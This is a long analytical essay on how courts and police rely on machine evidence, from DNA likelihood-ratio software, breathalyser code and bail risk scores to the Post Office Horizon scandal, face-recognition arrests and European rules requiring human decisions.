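Both rows use the same chart. Under the first assumption it points weakly away from the suspect, and under the second it looks like overwhelming evidence against the suspect, because the program multiplies the ratios for separate locations. Real software bases its estimate on the heights of the peaks, and few samples would be this sensitive to the assumption. But the analyst cannot look up the right value for a particular stain.

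She can't compare the final ratio with a correct answer either. A laboratory can use a solution of known strength to test a device that measures alcohol. Steele and Balding, two statisticians quoted in *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence*, explain that this is impossible for a likelihood ratio because it has "no underlying true value". It expresses uncertainty about an event, based on modelling assumptions. A confession would establish only that the suspect had contributed, not whether the software should have reported 4,000 or four million.

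### One sample, two programs

The role of such assumptions becomes visible when two programs analyse the same sample. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal criminal case in which laboratories had used both STRmix and TrueAllele, the most common programs in the United States. A 2024 commentary on Thompson's article adds that the defendant, accused of possessing drugs, had asked for DNA tests on two packages. Results from both programs favoured the explanation that he had not contributed to the sample. The ratio in favour of that explanation was 24 with STRmix and between 1.2 million and 16.7 million with TrueAllele, depending on the reference population.

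Both programs' results favoured the defendant, but the difference between them could still decide a case. Suppose a juror was 95 per cent sure from the other evidence that the defendant's DNA was on the package. A ratio of 24 in his favour should reduce that to about 44 per cent, and a ratio of 1.2 million to about one chance in 63,000. If the laboratory had run only one program, neither the juror nor the analyst would have known that the other would give a different ratio.

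Thompson traced the gap to subtle differences in how the programs modelled the data, how much DNA they estimated came from each contributor, and the threshold below which they ignored a peak. TrueAllele had also used an improvised procedure at some locations. He concluded that the results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions".

The programs' defenders consider the comparison unfair. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023) reply in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson* that the two programs had received different inputs, and that the results become more similar when the inputs do. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, gives the same reason in *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case*. STRmix disregards peaks below a certain height, whereas TrueAllele uses them all. This explains the gap well, but it doesn't settle which figure a court should use, because whether to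 count the small peaks is one of the decisions in dispute.

Large disagreements between programs don't seem typical. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of the field, reports that STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, usually come within a factor of ten of each other on mixtures. *Internal Validation of MaSTR™ Probabilistic Genotyping Software* found that MaSTR and EuroForMix generally agreed. But for one true contributor to a three-person mixture, MaSTR's likelihood ratio was 9,550 and EuroForMix's was four million. The sample was undiluted and contained equal amounts of DNA from all three people, so a faint trace can't account for the difference.

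### What validation leaves untested

Laboratories can reply that the software replaced worse methods. As DNA tests became more sensitive, analysts had to interpret mixtures with less material and an uncertain number of contributors. According to *First impressions matter*, critics found the earlier statistical methods flawed, and potentially biased when an analyst settled on one interpretation before estimating how rare it was. An analyst who knew the suspect's profile could favour an interpretation that included him. A program that weighs many interpretations by the same rules removes some of the analyst's freedom to do this.

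*When algorithms testify* stresses that the analyst still oversees important decisions and determines how to present the result to the court, so she can be complacent about that part of the work. She may not be able to recalculate the ratio, but she can ask whether the number of contributors she entered fits the chart and whether another plausible number would change the result.

The laboratories also rely on validation studies, running the software on DNA mixtures from known people. One study of STRmix covered 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories and reported consistent performance. Such tests can establish that a program rarely links a mixture to someone whose DNA is not in it but, as Roth notes, not whether a particular likelihood ratio is ten times too high.

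Very large ratios are especially hard to test. If a program's figures are right, people who did not contribute to the sample should receive a ratio of a million or more at most once in a million comparisons. Finding no such result in a few thousand comparisons would be consistent with that, but equally consistent with the program reporting a million when the ratio should have been 100,000. The study may therefore support the claim that false inclusions are rare without confirming the figure of a million that the prosecutor asks the jury to rely on.

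The test samples also have to resemble the evidence. Good results on fresh DNA from three unrelated people do little to show that a method will work on a degraded trace that may come from five people, two of them brothers. Thompson therefore calls for validation on known samples that closely replicate those in casework.

Roth cites the computer scientist Nathaniel Adams, who pointed out in 2018 that no financially independent body had tested STRmix. The program's creators have disclosed more than one coding error affecting match statistics. They said these errors could only have understated the link to a suspect. Even so, Roth observes, such an error could harm an innocent person who claims that someone else committed the crime, because the software would understate the evidence against the real culprit.

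### Inside a breath-test machine

A breath test does have a true value, and in New Jersey experts also examined the machine's code. The defence's expert counted 19,500 errors in the Alcotest 7110. In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), however, the Supreme Court of New Jersey found only one programming error that could make the machine report a wrong result, and it regarded most of the other complaints as stylistic or theoretical.

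The Alcotest measures each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell that reacts to alcohol. If the four readings from two breaths differ too much, the driver gives a third breath, and the machine should report the lowest acceptable reading. The program reserved memory for only four readings, so a third breath altered its stored copy of the second fuel-cell reading. If that reading was the lowest, the machine reported the next lowest instead, to the driver's disadvantage. The court estimated that up to 5 per cent of drivers would normally need a third breath.

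Because the printed report still listed all six readings correctly, the court kept the evidence but ordered the state to recalculate every three-breath result with a formula. Nobody could have seen the error without examining the code, but once the experts found it, officials could correct its effects by hand. A DNA analyst has no comparable list of correct readings from which to recalculate a likelihood ratio.

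The judges were more troubled by a change that the state had requested. A lower court had misstated how far apart the readings could be, in effect doubling the allowed difference. The state then had the manufacturer reprogram the machine to accept the wider difference, although the official responsible knew that the lower court's mathematics was wrong. After that, third tests almost disappeared. In one of the Supreme Court's examples, the readings are 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084, which average 0.086. Under the correct rule, all four must fall between 0.081 and 0.091, so the 0.080 reading makes the test invalid. The reprogrammed machine would have accepted the test, and an operator following the screen would have had no prompt to ask for another breath. The court ruled that such results could not be used to prove that a driver was over the legal alcohol limit.

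Fuel cells read low as they age, so the program raised the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of its distance from the infrared one. Neither independent expert noticed this adjustment, despite having access to the code. The manufacturer's programmer disclosed it near the end of his testimony. If a driver's infrared reading is 0.084 and her fuel-cell reading is 0.079, the adjustment can raise the second to just over the legal limit of 0.080.

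The defence objected that the two measurements were no longer independent, and the court conceded that the adjustment undercut the manufacturer's marketing. It accepted the adjustment anyway, because ageing cells do give low readings and the machine had measured known solutions accurately. It also ordered the state to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of once a year. Tests with known solutions are good evidence against a constant bias, but they would probably have missed the memory error, which arose only after a third breath. Another kind of test is needed to find errors like that.

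The court declined to impose general programming standards. In 2013, lawyers for 20 drivers complained that the state had not revised the software as ordered, but the court again found the test reliable, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). In December 2025, the court dismissed litigation over the successor model, the Alcotest 9510, in *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2025).

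The Alcotest's most damaging failure in New Jersey came from a skipped calibration step, not from its code. The step was a required check with a separate thermometer, the only temperature device in the process that the Alcotest's manufacturer had neither made nor calibrated. After the omission came to light, the state argued that the thermometer was an unnecessary redundancy and that ten things would have to go wrong at once to affect a result. According to a 2018 opinion published by the New Jersey Courts, the judge who heard the evidence found that three fairly minor errors could leave a machine miscalibrated without anyone noticing.

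That ruling cast doubt on about 20,000 drink-driving cases, according to WHYY's *20,000 DWI cases cast in doubt by N.J. Supreme Court ruling*. One defendant, Eileen Cassidy, had pleaded guilty when the only evidence of her blood-alcohol level was an Alcotest reading. She asked to withdraw her plea after learning of the calibration problem, but died before the court ruled.

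## Judges, jurors and courts that trust the machine

Judges and jurors are the last people to check a machine's output. By the time they see it, a detective has acted on it and an examiner may have written a report about it. Roth feared that judges would rubber-stamp risk scores and that juries would defer to machines because they seem objective. Researchers have tested whether judges rubber-stamp the scores in real courts, mostly in bail decisions. They know much less about jurors, or about how anyone treats machine output that a prosecutor offers as proof of guilt.

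### Judges who see a risk score

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the suspect without bail or require cash. In dozens of jurisdictions, the judge first receives a Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It uses the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A local formula then converts the scores into a recommendation.

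Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A single judge took part and saw the PSA in about half of the cases. In that half, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 75.5 per cent of the time. Little of that agreement appears to be deference, because in the other half the judge matched the recommendation 69.9 per cent of the time without seeing it, a difference of only 5.6 percentage points. Raji and Liu's J measures how often a judge gives up a different view of her own. By that measure, seeing the PSA changed the outcome in roughly one in five of the cases where judge and tool would otherwise have disagreed.

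*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases from four counties in Utah. The conditions seem ideal for complacency, because the judges worked from a written file in an online system, with no hearing or argument from either side, and had to rule on probable cause for the arrest at the same time. The table shows how often decisions in the two trials matched the tool's recommendation, with percentages calculated from the published figures.

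| | Wisconsin, PSA hidden | Wisconsin, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Tool recommended release without bail | 85% | 89% | 20% | 28% |
| Tool recommended against it | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |

The Wisconsin judge was more lenient than the tool, while the Utah judges were much harsher. In both places, judges largely kept to their own policy after seeing the recommendation. Even when they saw the PSA, the Utah judges refused release without bail to nearly three-quarters of the people for whom the tool recommended it.

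It is harder to find out whether the PSA improved the decisions, because the trial had the same problem of unobserved behaviour as Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the random assignment to solve part of this problem. Suppose that each half of the trial contains 600 people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 500 of them without the PSA and 520 with it, the number who face unnecessary bail falls from 100 to 80. The difference is 20 whether the total is 600 or 700, so the researchers can compare the errors in the two halves without knowing the total.

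They found no significant difference. The judge agreed with the PSA slightly more often but made about as many mistakes. Following the PSA in every case would have been worse than the judge's own decisions, at least for predicting missed court dates and violent crime, because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have caused no trouble.

A small average effect can hide opposite effects on different groups. An earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. But it found some evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men with high scores. The data were preliminary, and a later review reports that the finding of no change in error rates holds for both sexes. Both results could be true, since a judge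 can treat two groups differently without making more mistakes overall.

The Wisconsin trial may also understate how much judges would defer to the PSA if they saw it in every case. Raji and Liu point out that people like to be consistent. A judge who sees a score only in even-numbered cases may ignore it so as to treat everyone alike, but might begin to rely on it if every case had one. Their argument rests on models of how judges might behave, so it is a reason for caution about the trial's result but does not show that deference would rise.

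### Which overrides help

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk tools in bail, sentencing and parole. They conclude that the tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". They report that the Wisconsin judge followed the PSA 70 per cent of the time. The judge agreed with it about as often without seeing it, so the case against over-reliance is even stronger than this figure implies.

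The other studies in the review had mostly similar results. In one laboratory experiment, participants changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7 per cent of cases. In another, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it, but much worse than the algorithm alone. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies linked risk tools to small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, though more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

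Stevenson and Doleac studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its influence on judges declined over time. The usual account of complacency predicts the opposite, that people check a machine less as they get used to it. The decline also weakens Raji and Liu's concern, since the Virginia tool was in regular use and not limited to half of the cases. But the tool's influence could have declined either because judges had learned its weaknesses or because they had stopped reading it.

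Stevenson and Doleac's study also suggests that independence from the tool is not always good. Judges tended to depart from its advice in favour of defendants who were married or had a job, but towards longer sentences for Black defendants. The reviewers suspect bias against people outside the judges' own group. Counting overrides would not reveal these differences in how judges treated defendants.

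Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges to find what separates useful overrides from harmful ones. A subset of the judges made better decisions than the algorithm. To explain why, the researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address or aggravating circumstances. The better and weaker judges used this information differently. The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though such an address did little to predict misconduct before trial. Because the study covered so few judges, the finding is only suggestive.

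Some evidence suggests that judges in Utah have the same skill. In cases where the tool recommended release but the judge had not seen the PSA, police later rearrested 14 per cent of suspects given cash bail and 9.8 per cent of those released without it. The judges may have noticed signs of danger in the officer's sworn account of the arrest. But bail can itself change what people do, for instance by causing them to lose a job, and Imai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from these raw rates.

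Judges who resist a computer may still defer to other people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If the prosecutor has already adopted a machine's result, a judge who defers to the prosecutor will adopt it too, without seeing a score. An experiment that randomises what the judge sees cannot detect this, because the machine would have influenced both groups equally.

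### From a forecast to proof of guilt

Among legal uses of AI, the review covers only predictive risk tools, partly because their forecasts can be checked against later events. Most of the good studies of these tools come from the United States and concern only a handful of them. There are further reasons to doubt that the review's conclusion applies to a DNA statistic or a breath test at trial.

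A bail judge can form an opinion without the tool. The PSA report lists the nine facts behind the score, and a judge who has handled hundreds of arrests has her own view of a 19-year-old who has missed two court dates. She can compare the recommendation with that view and reject it. A juror who hears that the evidence is 1.2 million times more probable if the defendant contributed to a DNA sample has no estimate of her own to compare with the figure. Having one seems to reduce people's reliance on an algorithm. *Human Psychology and Robot Evidence in the Courtroom* (Beale and Lawrence, 2024) describes research in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, but this preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less, and were less accurate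 as a result. Bail judges resemble those professionals, while a juror with a DNA statistic is closer to the people choosing between an algorithm's advice and another person's.

A judge can also reject a risk score without thinking it is wrong. She may accept that a suspect has a 30 per cent chance of missing court and consider that too low to justify bail. Judges in Wisconsin and Utah leaned in opposite directions, which suggests that much of their disagreement with the PSA was of this kind. A juror who rejects a blood-alcohol reading of 0.11 in a per se case has less freedom, because she must either believe that the device failed or acquit despite the law.

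Risk tools are not very accurate, which makes them easier to reject. Researchers often measure accuracy by how often a tool gives a person who reoffended a higher score than a person who did not. Guessing would be right half the time. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put six pretrial tools between 64 and 73 per cent. Judges who have seen defendants rated low-risk return to court on new charges know that the scores can be wrong. Jurors usually see one DNA result in their lives and get no such feedback.

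None of this proves that jurors defer to machine evidence. A juror who cannot recalculate a likelihood ratio can still acquit because of a solid alibi, just as a detective can clear a suspect with time cards. But judges in the bail trials were well placed to resist the advice they received, so the trials offer little reassurance about evidence that the fact-finder cannot assess.

### Experiments with mock jurors

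Jury experiments should fill this gap, but few address it directly. The newest, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), concerns compensation for harm rather than guilt. In two cases involving an AI system, 199 American mock jurors divided the fault among the victim, the user, whoever had deployed the system, and the system itself. A third of them gave the system some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. The jurors often shifted the system's share to the victim and the user.

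Something similar could happen in the drowsiness case. If the car's warning came late, a juror might at first put part of the blame on the warning system. Once the judge explains that only the driver is on trial, the juror may shift that blame to him, although a late warning should count in his favour. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test criminal liability, but if it is right, a machine's failure could harm a defendant even when jurors notice the failure.

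In the last phase of the experiment, the participants saw how their percentages of fault would affect compensation, including under rules that make it change abruptly at a certain level of fault. This rarely altered their findings. When it did, they tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption unrelated to the rule, so their explanations were unreliable evidence of why they had changed their findings. A lawyer who asks jurors after a trial whether they relied on a machine may get an equally unreliable answer.

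Other experiments come closer to criminal trials. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) compare how far jurors rely on human judges and on AI, which they note little research had done. Their two preregistered experiments had 1,735 and 1,731 participants in Japan, where citizens help to decide sentences. The participants read murder cases with and without mitigating circumstances and chose between degrees of leniency. The study is therefore relevant to mercy, but it doesn't measure whether jurors believe machine evidence of guilt.

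*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports an experiment in which participants read witness statements about a homicide, threats or a trespass and estimated the probability that the defendant was guilty, with support from an AI. This AI assessed the defendant's guilt as a whole, whereas a breath-test device or a DNA program supplies one piece of evidence that jurors have to combine with the rest.

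A direct test would give several groups of jurors the same case. One group would receive a correct machine result, another a false one that a document in the file contradicts, and a third no machine result at all. If jurors with the false result convicted more often than those with none, despite the document, they would be making the commission errors that Skitka found in her student pilots. A fourth group could hear the same false result from a human expert, so that researchers could distinguish trust in machines from trust in experts.

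Some older research suggests that jurors may give machine evidence too little weight. Beale and Lawrence report that jurors typically prefer an eyewitness to circumstantial evidence such as DNA, although the DNA may be statistically more reliable. An eyewitness tells a single story that jurors can picture, and people tend to think an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. With DNA evidence, jurors get a probability and must work out how the defendant's cells reached the object. Jurors also treat a witness's confidence as a sign of accuracy, though the two are only weakly related.

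This complicates the claim that juries are in awe of machines. A jury could give too little weight to a sound DNA result when the defence has a confident eyewitness, and too much to a poor one when there is no other story to believe. It also means a prosecutor can give machine evidence some of the qualities of a human witness and so make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

### A machine with a name and a voice

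Beale and Lawrence gather evidence that people respond socially to robots, even when they know a robot has no mind. They use "robot" broadly enough to include a car's automatic braking. In one experiment, participants rode in a simulated self-driving car that was in a crash another driver had clearly caused. Some had a car with a name, a gender and a human voice, while others had one that drove identically but lacked these features. The people with the humanlike car trusted it more, both before and after the crash, and blamed it less.

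Other studies found that small changes had similar effects. People were more reluctant to hit a bug-like robot with a mallet when it was introduced as "Frank", with a friendly character and a favourite colour. Participants were more willing to take health advice from a robot with big eyes. When a robot wrongly withheld a $20 reward from people, nearly two-thirds of them thought it was morally to blame. People also pay more attention to a robot in the same room than to one on a screen.

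A manufacturer might give a drowsiness detector a calm voice and a name so that drivers will heed it. If a prosecutor later plays the recorded warning in court, jurors may feel that the driver ignored someone who was worried about him. A printed log entry with the same time and alert would probably affect them less, though it would be equally good evidence that the driver was tired. Lawyers already choose and coach human witnesses for their manner, as Beale and Lawrence acknowledge, so the distortion isn't new. But a company can test a voice on thousands of customers before any jury hears it, and parties with more money may be able to present more persuasive machines.

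Humanlike design can also protect a manufacturer. In hypothetical crashes where a human driver and an automated system had both made mistakes, participants put less of the blame on the system. A driver on trial might therefore have trouble persuading jurors that the car contributed to the accident. This finding fits with the jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* who moved the AI's share of the fault to people. It fits less clearly with the one-third of jurors in that study who blamed the AI in the first place, but they could divide the fault among several parties, so they may still have blamed humans more.

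Beale and Lawrence see advantages in machine witnesses too. People fill gaps in their memory with things they learned later, whereas a device can store what its sensors recorded and reproduce it unchanged. This is persuasive for a video recording, but the drowsiness detector keeps only its conclusion, which nobody can check. Beale and Lawrence also suggest that a machine's stated confidence may be a better sign of accuracy than a human witness's. But a figure such as "80 per cent certain" is informative only if the system turns out to be right in about 80 per cent of such cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of risk tools report whether the predicted probabilities match what happened.

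Beale and Lawrence suggest that expert decision-makers might be less easily misled. Their example is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents with panels of specialists and involves the manufacturers. Its findings about an accident's cause are not admissible in court, and Beale and Lawrence consider its process entirely unsuited to criminal justice. Experts can also be misled, as Rosbach's pathologists showed. Knowing a car's sensors well may stop an engineer from thinking of the car as a person, but it won't necessarily make her question a number that looks right.

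Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories and consumer research. Beale and Lawrence assume that the same reactions occur in a courtroom and call that a significant assumption. Jurors hear opposing arguments, deliberate for hours and know that someone may go to prison. These conditions could weaken a first impression or give it more time to strengthen.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

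In Britain, courts trusted a faulty computer system for 15 years, whereas experiments last an hour or so. The defendants also had no means of finding the system's errors, while participants in experiments can always find the error if they look. Horizon was the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office from 1999. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Between 2000 and 2015, the Post Office secured more than 700 convictions, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. In 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that Horizon contained defects that could cause unexplained discrepancies in branch accounts. In 2024, Parliament passed an Act to quash the convictions that courts had not yet overturned.

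The law of evidence had changed just before the prosecutions began. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer's output had to show that the computer was operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the output inaccurate. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise.

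According to *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (Lawal, Paul and colleagues, 2025), courts had long presumed that mechanical instruments were working properly, so they didn't need an expert to testify about every speedometer. The Law Commission expected the same presumption to work fairly for computers because a defendant would need only a little evidence to rebut it. It also assumed that courts would not convict someone who had no means of challenging the system. The lawyer Paul Marshall, cited in the Solicitors Journal, says this reasoning rests on the mistaken beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that most errors result from what operators type. For example, a sub-postmaster could see a shortfall on the screen but not the bug that had caused it.

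Even a true belief that a computer usually works can mislead a court. Suppose 10,000 branches use a system that handles the accounts correctly in 99.5 per cent of them each year and shows a false shortfall in the other 50. If 100 sub-postmasters steal money in the same year, investigators will find 150 shortfalls, a third of them false. Prosecutors bring only the branches with shortfalls to court, so the error rate among those cases is one third rather than 0.5 per cent. The presumption that the computer was working properly may lead a judge to rely on the lower rate.

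People disagree about whether the presumption or the Post Office's conduct was to blame for the wrongful convictions. Lawal and colleagues think it was "precisely the presumption of reliability" that allowed them. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) instead attributes them to deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, and warns that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court.

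Much supports the government's account. Evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs that sub-postmasters could not have noticed, and did not tell the people it prosecuted. Evidence that the computer was faulty can rebut the presumption, and the Post Office's records of bugs would have been such evidence. If the defendants had received them, many could have challenged Horizon under the existing rule. After the prosecutions ended, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to prevent sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* (2026).

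But the rule determined how much the Post Office could achieve by staying silent. Under section 69, it would have had to show in each case that Horizon was working properly, and anyone who vouched for the system while knowing of its bugs would have risked prosecution for perjury. Under the presumption, it did not have to prove this until a defendant produced evidence to the contrary, and it held most of that evidence itself. The Post Office seems to have understood this advantage, because it had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it. A determined liar could also have got around section 69, but a prosecutor who merely preferred not to look into complaints about the software would have found that much harder.

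Complacency explains less of the harm than it may seem to. People at the Post Office who knew of the bugs and let prosecutions continue already had the information that a check would have produced. The law required judges to presume that Horizon worked, and the records that would have alarmed them were hidden. A careful judge could still have asked who else had reported unexplained shortfalls. But each court saw one defendant who blamed the computer, as a thief might, and only the Post Office and Fujitsu could see how many others had made the same complaint.

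Reform has been slow. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption. The ministry was considering whether to treat the output of software differently from text messages and other material that a computer only stores. It also worried that cases would take longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked. Jo Hamilton, one of the wrongly convicted sub-postmasters, told Computer Weekly that the prosecution should have to prove that the computer was working (*Government calls for expert views on computer evidence*).

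Lawal and colleagues want the same, but with more scrutiny for some systems than for others. Regulated devices that follow fixed rules, such as speedometers, would receive the least, which would preserve the time the presumption saves on them. Semi-automated systems would receive more, and complex systems that work with probabilities the most. Manufacturers and police would have to provide error reports, maintenance records and logs. The Solicitors Journal reported in October 2025 that the presumption was still in force. It also pointed to revelations that the courts' own administration had covered up a software bug that caused evidence to disappear or appear lost.

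If disclosure is the main protection against another Horizon, it matters who searches the files. British prosecutors must search the material they hold for anything that could undermine their case or help the defence, and a fraud investigation may involve millions of documents. The government plans to modernise this work, and Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* (2026) considers what could happen when AI does much of the searching. Software searching for fraud may find emails containing the word "fraud" but miss a dull message about a recurring discrepancy. If the prosecutor reads only what the software selects, the defence may never receive that message. The defendant would then be in much the same position as a sub-postmaster, although nobody had decided to conceal anything.

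### The Danish phone records

Denmark's courts had a similar problem, though no cover-up like the one over Horizon is known. Police there use phone company records as circumstantial evidence that a suspect called someone or was in a certain place. In 2019, it emerged that some of this data was wrong, partly because certain companies had changed how they processed their records without the police knowing. The authorities ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases, and several people left prison as a result.

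A phone company keeps these records mainly to serve its customers and has no particular reason to consider how a change in its data will affect a murder trial. The police received records that looked the same as before and kept using them. By the time a judge saw evidence placing a suspect's phone near a crime scene, the data might have passed through the company's processing and the police's own analysis, and nothing in the result would have shown that either step had gone wrong.

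Most of the errors in the Danish case were human, not mechanical, so it does not show that the computers were unfit for the work. It can also be explained without a legal presumption. The police appear to have been unaware of the faults, whereas some people at the Post Office knew about Horizon's bugs. The Danish case is therefore the better example of automation complacency, at least on the part of the police. Because the records could help to convict people of serious crimes, they needed regular tests to check that they were still correct.

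The judges are harder to accuse of complacency. They could have asked when someone had last tested the data, but they could not have detected the error from an individual case unless the suspect had strong proof of being elsewhere. A police officer could have detected it fairly easily by carrying a phone along a known route, making some calls, and comparing the resulting records with where she had been. Repeating that test every few months would have given the police a good chance of noticing when a company changed its processing.

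## Rules that require a human decision

Lawmakers and courts have several kinds of rules for keeping a person in charge of machine evidence. Some forbid officials from acting on a machine's output alone, and others require someone to oversee the system. Rules of evidence limit what a court may admit, and a few proposals would make a person answer for the output at trial. A detective who approves face matches without opening the images could comply with some of these rules but not others, depending on whether they require more than her signature.

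### The strike-out test

One way to test whether a human decision was real is to remove the machine's output and everything it led to, and see what evidence remains. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes a version of this test for face recognition, checking whether reliable evidence would still connect a person to the crime if the name the software suggested were removed from the case file.

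"Everything it led to" should be read narrowly, so that the test removes only evidence whose result the machine's choice could have influenced. Suppose software identifies a man as a shoplifter because he looks like the thief, and police then find his fingerprint on a box the thief handled. They took his prints only because of the match, but looking like the thief would not have put his fingerprint on the box, so the print should still count. If a witness picks him from a line-up, that evidence should be removed, because the witness could be responding to the same resemblance that produced the match.

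Four hypothetical case files against this man show how the test differs from a plain ban on acting solely on a match, and from the rule Detroit's police accepted in 2024.

| Evidence besides the match | Ban on acting solely on the match | Detroit's rule | Strike-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A detective's comparison of the same two photos | May pass | Fails | Fails |
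| A witness's pick from a line-up built on the match | Probably passes | Fails | Fails |
| The man's fingerprint on the box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The test does not measure how strong the remaining evidence is. A record showing that the man lives in the same city would pass the test but prove almost nothing. The test also needs adjusting for live face recognition, which police often use to find someone a court has already ordered them to arrest. The evidence for that warrant predates the match, so the officer only has to confirm that the person in front of her is the one named in the warrant.

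Police in Western Australia may not arrest anyone on a live facial recognition alert alone. In a 2026 trial, they scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The force reported this as an error rate of 0.0009 per cent of faces scanned. But an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which was nearly 4 per cent.

### Europe's ban on decisions "based solely" on a machine

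The European Union's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 sets data-protection rules for police and prosecutors. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person. A national law may authorise such decisions, but only with safeguards that include the right to human intervention.

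The AI Act adds a more specific rule for searches of recorded images, such as the one that returned Dillon. Under Article 26(10), law enforcement authorities may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of such a search. Article 5 contains a similar ban for live systems.

Article 26(10) also requires a judge, or another authority whose decision is binding, to authorise a search for a suspect or convicted person within 48 hours at the latest. This does not apply when police are first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Most of the known wrongful arrests began that way, with police trying to identify an unknown face. In the United States, *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) proposes regulating the technology through warrants for the search itself. A judge who decides before the search can't defer to its result, but also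 can't tell whether that result will be right.

The word "solely" weakens the European bans, because a detective who glances at two photos before signing has added a human step and could claim that the decision was hers. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar claim in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and supplied the scores to banks. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said that the banks made the decisions.

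The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried that nobody would otherwise have to explain the result, because SCHUFA would deny having made a decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

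The judgment interprets the General Data Protection Regulation, so it doesn't directly bind courts that apply the police directive. But by analogy, if a police force arrested nearly everyone its software named, the match could count as the decision no matter who signed the papers. That would close much of the gap left by "solely". It would also bring back the problem with agreement rates, since a careful reviewer of accurate software will nearly always agree with it. Courts would learn more from how officials acted when other evidence contradicted the software. A detective who follows matches only when they name people she already suspects might escape the SCHUFA test, because she overrides the software so often.

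### Detroit after Robert Williams

Detroit's rule is stricter because it specifies what must accompany the match. Police there arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face recognition lead. In his lawsuit, the ACLU quoted Detroit's former police chief, James Craig, who estimated that the technology would misidentify people "96 percent of the time" if police used it by itself. Although nobody had measured that error rate, it shows why a line-up cannot make a poor lead reliable. If only four leads in a hundred were correct, and witnesses picked half of the guilty suspects and 30 per cent of the innocent lookalikes, more than nine in ten of the people they picked would be innocent.

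According to Eurasia Review, the 2024 settlement bars detectives from holding a line-up based on a match alone, or seeking an arrest warrant based only on a match and the line-up identification that followed. They must document independent, reliable evidence and get a supervisor's review. The supervisor may be as complacent as the detective, but a file with no independent evidence breaks the rule even if both sign it, and a defence lawyer can see that the evidence is missing.

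The Constitution offered less protection to Porcha Woodruff. Detroit police arrested her in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and she spent ten hours in jail before they admitted she was the wrong suspect. The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief in her lawsuit that a witness identification based solely on a face recognition result is inherently suggestive. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Judge Judith Levy called the arrest troubling but dismissed the claim against the officer who had prepared the warrant. Levy found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, and that the officer had not immediately known of anything that ruled Woodruff out as an accomplice in the carjacking. Under this approach, an officer can avoid liability because she has not yet found the evidence against the match.

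### Osorio v. Kilmer

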